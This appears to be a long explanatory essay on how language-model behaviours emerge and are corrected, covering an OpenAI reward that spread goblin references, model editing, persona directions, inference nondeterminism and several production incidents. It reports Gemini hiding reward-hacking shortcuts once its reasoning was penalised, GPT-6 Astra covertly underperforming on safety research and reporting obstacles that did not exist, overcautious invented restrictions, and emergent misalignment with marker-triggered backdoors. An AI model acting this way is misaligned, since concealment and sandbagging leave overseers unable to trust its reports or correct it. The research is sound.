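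OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy personality to the model's general behaviour. This is plausible because a language model uses the same parameters for every personality, and the system prompt is part of its input text. Training that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others. In a conventional program, a programmer could restrict goblins to Nerdy answers by writing the condition "if the personality is Nerdy", which the program would check every time.

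The parallel rise isn't conclusive, since some other part of the training could have increased both rates. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and keep everything else the same, but OpenAI doesn't report having done this. It relies instead on several consistent pieces of evidence: the concentration of goblins in one personality, the scores that favoured them, the parallel rise, and what staff then found in the training data for the next model.

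Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning treats every word of these answers as correct, including "goblin", whether or not that word had anything to do with why the developers kept the answer. The model then mentions goblins more often, so more of them end up in the next collection of examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that the model had a similar habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of the mentions of frogs were justified.

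This loop helped the habit outlast the Nerdy personality. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4's answers fell. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Amazon's lease manager had also continued to have problems after the original fault was gone, but the goblin loop was much slower and passed from one model to the next through training data.

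Each model learned its habit of mentioning goblins, and the growth of that habit over several models was also emergent. Scoring answers for playfulness, saving the good ones and fine-tuning on them are all reasonable steps, and none of them specifies that each new model should mention goblins more than the last.

### Two repairs

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. This deals with the cause, but it can only help models trained afterwards, whereas a correction to ordinary code works the next time the program runs. The filter also catches only the words that someone has noticed and, if it is too broad, could also remove sensible answers about frogs.

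When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees immediately noticed the goblin references, and the company added a written instruction as a quicker fix. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, various other creatures or animals in general unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI had published Codex's instructions on the software site GitHub, where members of the public found the line. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the line appeared twice.

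The instruction took effect as soon as OpenAI added it to a prompt, but it applied only there and did not remove the model's learned tendency to mention goblins. Because it covered all animals, it discouraged harmless comparisons with horses as well as unwanted ones with goblins.

OpenAI also published a short command that lets users undo this repair. It copies Codex's instructions, leaves out every line containing the word "goblins", and starts the program with the rest. Hofstadter jokingly proposed this kind of fix for the computer with 35 users, and it works here because a person wrote the instruction as text. Searching GPT-5.5's parameter file for "goblins" would not find the habit, although researchers can sometimes locate and change a trait inside a network by other methods.

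### What people had specified

People wrote the Nerdy prompt, designed the reward and decided to reuse the model's answers, but none of them decided that ChatGPT should talk about goblins. OpenAI says it rewarded the creature metaphors unknowingly.

The reward is the hardest part to classify. OpenAI doesn't describe how it worked, but playfulness is difficult to define in ordinary code, so the scorer was probably another language model with written instructions for judging style. If so, the instructions were explicitly programmed, but the scorer's tendency to favour goblins was learned, as was ChatGPT's habit. Someone who read the instructions might therefore have found nothing wrong with them.

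A rule that rejects passwords shorter than 12 characters specifies exactly what the website will do, whereas a reward only specifies how to score an answer after the model has produced it. Many different habits can raise that score, and training may strengthen any of them. Developers who want to know what a reward encourages therefore have to examine the answers that score well, as OpenAI eventually did.

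### A penalty that hid shortcuts

In October 2026 Google reported another case in which scoring had an unintended effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to safety for its new model and was accompanied by a long safety report. Developers monitor the reasoning that such a model writes out, looking for signs of bad behaviour. One sign is a plan to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem.

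In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who looked only there would have thought the problem was getting better. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

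Google could check its explanation against a comparable run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. A single comparison is weak evidence, because two training runs can differ widely by chance, but it tests the cause more directly than anything in OpenAI's account of the goblins. The remedy is also simple in principle. Google's policy, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid using its monitors' output as a training signal.

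### A habit without a known cause

OpenAI's investigation of its GPT-6 Astra model, published in November 2026 as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, was less conclusive. Its researchers had noticed that when they used Astra for AI safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. To test this, they gave it pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only details such as the names and comments in the code, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

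Most of the gap remained when the researchers left out cases where Astra openly refused or wrote in its reasoning that it would hold back. The gap nearly disappeared, falling to 0.75 percentage points, when they left out every case where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Adding an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was overcautious about work that looked risky, and it found no evidence of a deliberate strategy to obstruct safety research. That explanation describes when the behaviour occurs, but doesn't identify what in the training produced it.

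OpenAI looked for the cause much as it had with the goblins. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the scoring programs was a possible cause because, in certain tests, it rated quietly doing less work above both an open refusal and a complete answer. A reward that favoured the wrong outputs had been the central clue in the goblin case, but here OpenAI couldn't establish that the scoring program had caused the behaviour.

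The goblins were also much easier to trace, because a computer can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers and sort those answers by personality, reward and date. Poor work on a research task contains no such word. OpenAI needed matched tasks and a hidden marking scheme to recognise it, and even then could measure the problem only as a difference between averages.

A second possible cause was a fine-tuning dataset that made models more likely to invent restrictions or stop work in the name of safety. When OpenAI subtracted the parameter changes from training on this dataset from the finished model, the gap disappeared. But further experiments didn't show that the dataset could account for Astra's behaviour by itself. The subtraction may also have counteracted a tendency that came from elsewhere in the training, so removing a behaviour this way doesn't necessarily show where it came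 from.

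## Finding and changing what a network has stored

OpenAI could discourage talk of goblins by adding a line of text, but the habit was stored somewhere in the model's parameters. Researchers have tried to find where a neural network stores something and change it there, as Hofstadter jokingly proposed for the computer with 35 users. They have worked most on single facts, because it is easy to check whether a model's answer has changed.

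### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a language model recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran the model on the same sentence under three conditions:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its internal activity.
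2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. They keep the noise but restore the recorded activity at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activity carried information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for every layer and token. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity of layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers contributed most of this effect. They concluded that these layers retrieve stored information about the Space Needle once its name is complete, and that attention heads in later layers move the information about its city to the end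 of the sentence.

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts there. The last step of a feed-forward part multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. They treat the input list as a key, which identifies the subject, and the output list as a value, which contains information about it. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a key has 16,384 numbers and a value has 4,096, but an example with two numbers in each is enough to show how an edit works.

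Suppose that the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). The first number of a value stands for Paris and the second for Rome. If a and b are the two numbers of the key, the original weights might be:

Paris = 1 × a + 0.5 × b

Rome = 0 × a + 0 × b

Both buildings score 1 for Paris and 0 for Rome. The simplest way to move the tower is to change only the weights for a, to 0 for Paris and 1 for Rome. But the Louvre's key also contains some a, so most of the Louvre moves too. The method of Meng and colleagues, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), instead calculates a change that gives the tower its new value and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

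Paris = 0 × a + 1.25 × b

Rome = 1 × a − 0.75 × b

| Weights | Eiffel Tower | Louvre |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Paris 1, Rome 0 | Paris 1, Rome 0 |
| Only the weights for a changed | Paris 0, Rome 1 | Paris 0.4, Rome 0.6 |
| Changed by ROME's method | Paris 0, Rome 1 | Paris 1, Rome 0 |

The general rule is

new matrix = old matrix + (new value − old value) × (a row of numbers)

In the example, the change in value is (−1, 1) and the row is (1, −0.75). Multiplying the row by the tower's key gives 1, so the tower gets the whole change. Multiplying it by the Louvre's key gives 0, so the Louvre doesn't change. With only two numbers per key, the edit can't also protect a third subject. A subject with the key (0.8, 0.6) would have 0.35 moved from its Paris score to its Rome score. Real keys have many more numbers, so an edit can protect more subjects, but a real layer also has to handle far more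 of them.

ROME finds the new value by testing candidates inside the running model until the model predicts "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model categorises the Eiffel Tower. The edit then changes nearly all of the roughly 67 million weights in one of GPT-J's matrices, most of them very slightly.

After this edit, GPT-J gave directions from Berlin as if the tower were in Rome, and suggested Roman sights nearby. Meng and colleagues also inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just as reliably, but reduced that figure to 40.4%.

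### An edit can work where the fact isn't stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the success of these edits shows that tracing had found where the model stores its facts. It used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If the location mattered, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing had found there, but the correlation between tracing results and edit success at that layer was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was close to zero.

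The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The average edit achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task that closely resembled tracing. Tracing did help predict success on that task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

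ROME's way of choosing a value may explain this. Because it tests each candidate in the whole network, it can find one strong enough to outweigh the contributions of the other layers, which may still contain "Paris". A successful edit therefore shows that a change in one place is enough to change the answer, but not that the model had stored the fact there.

### Related facts often don't follow

In a conventional database, every program that needs the Eiffel Tower's city can read it from the same field, so one correction reaches all of them. A ROME edit has a narrower effect. The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* tests edited models on prompts that don't name the subject. After an edit that moved the tower to Rome, the model still wrote about the Colosseum when prompted about Rome, and still placed the tower in Paris when prompted about Paris. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle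 Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model still answered "French" if the prompt identified her only by one of her films.

Meng and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem, noting that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) finds more generally that editing methods are much less effective on facts that follow logically from the edited fact than on the edited fact itself.

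Edits can also spread to subjects with similar keys. "But is it really in Rome?" reports that changing what a model associated with the word "cheese" sometimes affected "cheddar" but had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese. The edit acts on the numbers that represent a word, and these can differ greatly between two words with the same meaning.

### Tests under realistic conditions

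Researchers had reported success rates of about 96% for editing methods, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found an average of only 38.5% when they used six methods to correct questions that a model had answered wrongly. Most of the difference came from the way earlier studies tested the edited models. On Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, with these results for ROME:

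| Change to the test | Apparent success |
|---|---|
| None: bare question, right answer fed in token by token | 98.5% |
| Put a task instruction before the question | 93.0% |
| Make the model continue from its own words | 85.1% |
| Have another model judge the answer, instead of counting matching tokens | 78.3% |
| Let the model continue until it stops by itself | 55.6% |

In the original test, the researchers supplied the right first word even if the model had got it wrong, so that mistake couldn't lead to a wrong second word. They also cut the answer to the expected length, which hid whatever came next. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly answered Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, then repeated the name over and over.

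A model in use would need many corrections. After 1,000 successive edits, the methods' average success rate on this kind of question was about 9%. A form of fine-tuning reached 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. The edits also damaged unrelated knowledge. In the three models Yang and colleagues tested, ROME left between 0% and 3% of unrelated answers intact.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested newer methods, including AlphaEdit, which its designers built to protect existing knowledge. These are scores out of 100 for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after a series of edits:

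| Version | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Inferences from the new facts | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 7.6 | 8 |
| New facts supplied in the prompt | 90 | 90 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

AlphaEdit did better on an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 69.5 on the edited facts but still only 8.6 on inferences from them. It also scored only 8.4 on unrelated questions, though even the unedited reasoning model scored only 15.5 on these. Edited reasoning models also sometimes began with the new fact and then returned to the old one as they reasoned.

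On tests of mathematics and other reasoning, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points after 10 edits with ROME, and almost to zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, the model lost little accuracy even after 100 edits. A method can therefore preserve a model's general abilities and still fail to make a new fact usable.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs because repeated edits can add up in directions where the network's activity normally varies very little, disturbing calculations in later layers. An edit that adds 0.02 makes no noticeable difference in a direction where activity normally varies by 5, but it is twice the usual variation in a direction where activity varies by 0.01. For ROME, larger relative changes were associated with worse results on all four measures, with correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For AlphaEdit, there was no clear relationship.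 They describe their theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

### Harmful answers from insecure code

A broad trait, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, seems even less likely than a fact to be stored in a place of its own. Yet a small amount of training can change such a trait throughout a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant writes code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no harmful opinions or advice.

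The fine-tuned model nearly always wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or suggested dangerous ways to relieve boredom. On eight questions the researchers selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

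In control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, so training on code alone didn't cause it. The effect also didn't appear when the training code was just as insecure but the user explained that it was for a computer security class, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as the code itself. Models trained to comply with harmful requests accepted more of them than the models trained on insecure code did, but gave far fewer harmful answers to ordinary questions, so a general weakening of safeguards couldn't explain the result either.

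Betley and colleagues also made the trait conditional by training models to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular marker. These models almost never gave harmful answers without the marker, but with it they gave them more often than the models trained on insecure code alone. A developer who didn't know about the marker could easily miss the problem in testing.

Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment because nobody expected it from the training data. It is a learned behaviour, even though the training examples covered only one narrow part of it.

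### A direction for a trait

To find such a trait inside a network, researchers usually look for a direction in its activity rather than a single neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with an imaginary three-neuron network whose average activity is (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it processes text about cats. These numbers define a direction, and the further the network's activity lies in that direction, the more likely the text is to be about cats.

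Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, used this idea in *Persona Vectors*. They instructed a model to behave maliciously and recorded its average activity as it answered questions, then did the same with instructions to be helpful. Subtracting the second average from the first gave a direction for malice. In a made-up example with three neurons, averages of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) would give the direction (0.6, 0, 0.4). The second value is 0 because that neuron was equally active in both cases.

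Adding this direction to a model's activity while it writes makes its answers more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so. Chen and colleagues found similar directions for flattery and for making things up. Fine-tuning on flawed data shifted a model's activity along these directions, and the size of the shift correlated with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97.

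In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers started instead with models that fine-tuning had already made harmful. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) outlines the earlier study's method. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, much as Anthropic's researchers did to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They selected the features whose activity had changed most during fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed.

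One feature with an especially large effect responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made their answers much less harmful. Fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored its earlier behaviour. The narrow training had apparently strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned from its training text, which would explain why insecure code affected its answers to unrelated questions.

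### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

Researchers can sometimes tell what a model was fine-tuned on without seeing the data or asking the model about the subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original version the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, recorded both models' activations on the first five tokens of each text, and averaged the difference.

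This difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. One model had been trained on examples of risky financial advice, and the words most closely associated with its difference included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers scaled up the difference, added it to the model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output was about tripling the risk to increase returns. Another model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, produced the phrase "cozy cat coffee".

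To avoid reading too much into such examples, the researchers had GPT-5 work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With these clues, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as when it could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The traces probably come from a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards finance. Removing this bias from the models' activity made them worse at predicting their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well, but it mostly eliminated the traces. The method is therefore less promising for a habit like the goblins, which ChatGPT picked up during a large and varied programme of training.

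### How specific the changes are

The directions for different traits partly overlap. Chen and colleagues also compared each trait with shifts along the directions for other traits, and found correlations from 0.34 to 0.86. Part of the overlap may come from the training data, since data that encourages one bad trait often encourages others too. Even so, someone who measures a shift towards malice can't assume that only malice has changed.

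Stronger adjustments have larger side effects. In the study of readable traces, the researchers had to search for the strongest adjustment that still left each model's text coherent. Chen and colleagues found that subtracting the direction for a trait such as malice from a finished model could lower its score on a general knowledge test. They had better results when they added the direction during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, fine-tuning built less of it into the parameters, and the model kept more of its general ability.

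These methods also differ in how long their effects last. Subtracting a direction from a model's activations as it runs leaves its parameters unchanged, so the correction lasts only while the subtraction is applied. Editing or fine-tuning the model changes the parameters themselves, so the correction and its side effects persist.

### Finding enough to act on

For years, researchers at Anthropic hoped to explain fully how a network works, in terms of understandable parts and the connections between them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's team has moved its main effort from that aim to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on these tools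 while its models are in use, but does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

The change also reflects a growing practical need, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and a developer who reads only their written reasoning may miss a problem. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. The team also investigates incidents in which Claude has behaved badly, and such an investigation can succeed without explaining the whole network. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

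The features researchers find are often less precise than their labels. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that seemed to represent God but also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. Different teams have also found different sets of features in the same model.

Some researchers are more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire ran preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this important progress but warns against comparing it directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because the two measure different things.

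Even if most neurons have one main function, a behaviour usually depends on many of them. Llama-3.1-8B needs 28 neurons in a single layer for much of its addition, and changing where a model locates the Eiffel Tower alters millions of weights that the model also uses for other subjects. But researchers can make those changes in a particular matrix, or adjust a trait along a particular direction, whereas Hofstadter's programmers had no such place to change the 35-user limit.

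## When the software around a model changes its answers

A language model's answers can change while its parameters stay the same. The parameters produce answers only when ordinary programs read them from a file, sort users' requests, carry out the arithmetic and pick each token. People wrote these programs, and like other software they have bugs and can behave differently under load. To a user, the effects can look like a change in what the model has learned.

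### The same question at a busy time

Most services can give different answers to the same request even when the temperature is 0 and the program always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), traces most of this variation to how many other people are using the service.

A model that is answering questions normally uses no operation whose result depends on which calculation finishes first. When He multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical to the last digit. This is evidence against what had been the usual explanation for varying answers, that a GPU does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

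The order of addition does matter, because a computer rounds after every step. The page gives this example, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Writing 1e20 + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits, but the usual number format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost in the first line. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

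Load affects this order because servers process requests in batches, and a busier service has larger batches. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain the effect with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. In a small batch, some of the GPU's processors would have nothing to do, so it splits the row between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). In a large batch there are enough rows to go round, and one processor adds up the whole row from left to right. Suppose that a is 100, the other three are 0.4, and the computer keeps three digits:

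- In the small batch, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.
- In the large batch, each 0.4 disappears in turn, and the total is 100.

Real rounding errors are usually much smaller than this, but a model does an enormous number of such sums for every token.

The content of other users' requests usually makes no difference to your answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that those requests affect only how the computer groups the sums. Mixture-of-experts models can be an exception, according to *DiFR* (2025). If each expert can take only a limited number of tokens from a batch, other people's text may determine which experts are available for yours.

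### From a rounding error to a different answer

A tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. If there are only two plausible tokens and one has probability p, a small change ε in its score lead over the other changes p by about p(1 − p)ε. With ε = 0.01, that is a quarter of a percentage point when p is 50% and a hundredth of a point when p is 99%. Measurements on several models and GPUs in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) fit this pattern, with variation that was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1.

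Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Those 992 answers included at least 72 different versions, so they must have split many more times later on.

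Once two answers to the same request differ, they rarely match again, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference and almost nowhere after it.

The answers can differ a lot in wording without getting worse. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school maths problems under three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems for a Qwen model and 484 for a Llama model, while the final answer changed on 33 and 16. Average accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

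This dependence on load is emergent, like the slowdown at 35 users, because no component specifies that the answer about Feynman's birthplace should depend on how busy the service is. Here, though, the load changes what the computer writes as well as how fast it writes.

### Making the answers repeatable

He and colleagues rewrote three kinds of kernel, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix slowed the service. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

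Gond and colleagues measured a larger loss of speed. In their test, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second normally and 415 in its repeatable mode, even though only one of the requests needed a repeatable answer. They proposed generating text at full speed, then checking the tokens for that one request in batches of a fixed size and redoing any that differed. This gave 911 tokens per second. CoRun instead pads each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model generates text.

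The slowdown has since shrunk. Xin and colleagues kept the fast kernels but stopped the software from choosing between them according to the batch, which raised the time per token by 4–17%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one of the leading Chinese models, describes kernels that add numbers in a fixed order during both training and use, with minimal loss of speed.

The problem also recurs in new code. AI agents now write many kernels, and their developers generally test them for speed and for results that are close enough to the correct ones. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published AI-written kernels to which the batch is relevant and found that 19 gave results that depended on it.

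### Three faults behind Claude

In August 2025, more and more users complained that Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the software around the models rather than in the models themselves.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of 1 million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of poor answers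 while others noticed nothing.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Anthropic gave no percentages for this fault or the next.

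The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so the most probable token could differ from one step to another. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second problem. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and models. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

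The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on what the program had done just before, or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money at busy times, but the company replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That reply describes its policy, and demand may still have accidentally influenced which requests the bug affected, because batch sizes depend on load.

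Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A simple calculation suggests another reason the routing error was hard to detect. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of a test right and every misrouted answer is wrong, which exaggerates the harm. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then lowers the score by 0.64 percentage points. The engineers would need more than 30,000 questions before the change and as many after it for that drop to reach two standard errors. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the score drops by 12.8 points, and about 100 questions before and 100 after would be enough.

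The complaints gave engineers few clues. Each fault caused different symptoms on different machines at different rates, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a load-balancing change that had seemed ordinary.

### An unchanged model that seemed less intelligent

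Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around its models:

| Change | Purpose | What users noticed | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Less intelligent answers | 7 April |
| 26 March: deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Cheaper restarts | Forgetfulness and repetition | 10 April |
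| 16 April: length limits in the system prompt | Less wordy answers | Worse code | 20 April |

The second change contained a bug. The program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after a break, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. Claude therefore carried on with a task without the record of why it had chosen its approach.

These faults seemed to change Claude's character. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away, with measurably less reasoning. Her observations could easily have suggested a newly trained model, although Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm all of them. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problems, partly because many of them weren't using the public version of the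 program.

The length limits were an explicit written instruction, like the one about goblins. They told the model to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The instruction passed several weeks of tests. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3%.

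### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and paused the bot's replies. Four days later, xAI apologised and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July changed code that runs before the model. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours and contained outdated code that made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the fault more specifically, as an old instruction that had slipped back into the system prompt and led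 Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X. xAI removed the code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

There are reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had deliberately added an instruction to Grok's public prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on had probably all contributed. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references unprompted. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI had mentioned training and updating the model.

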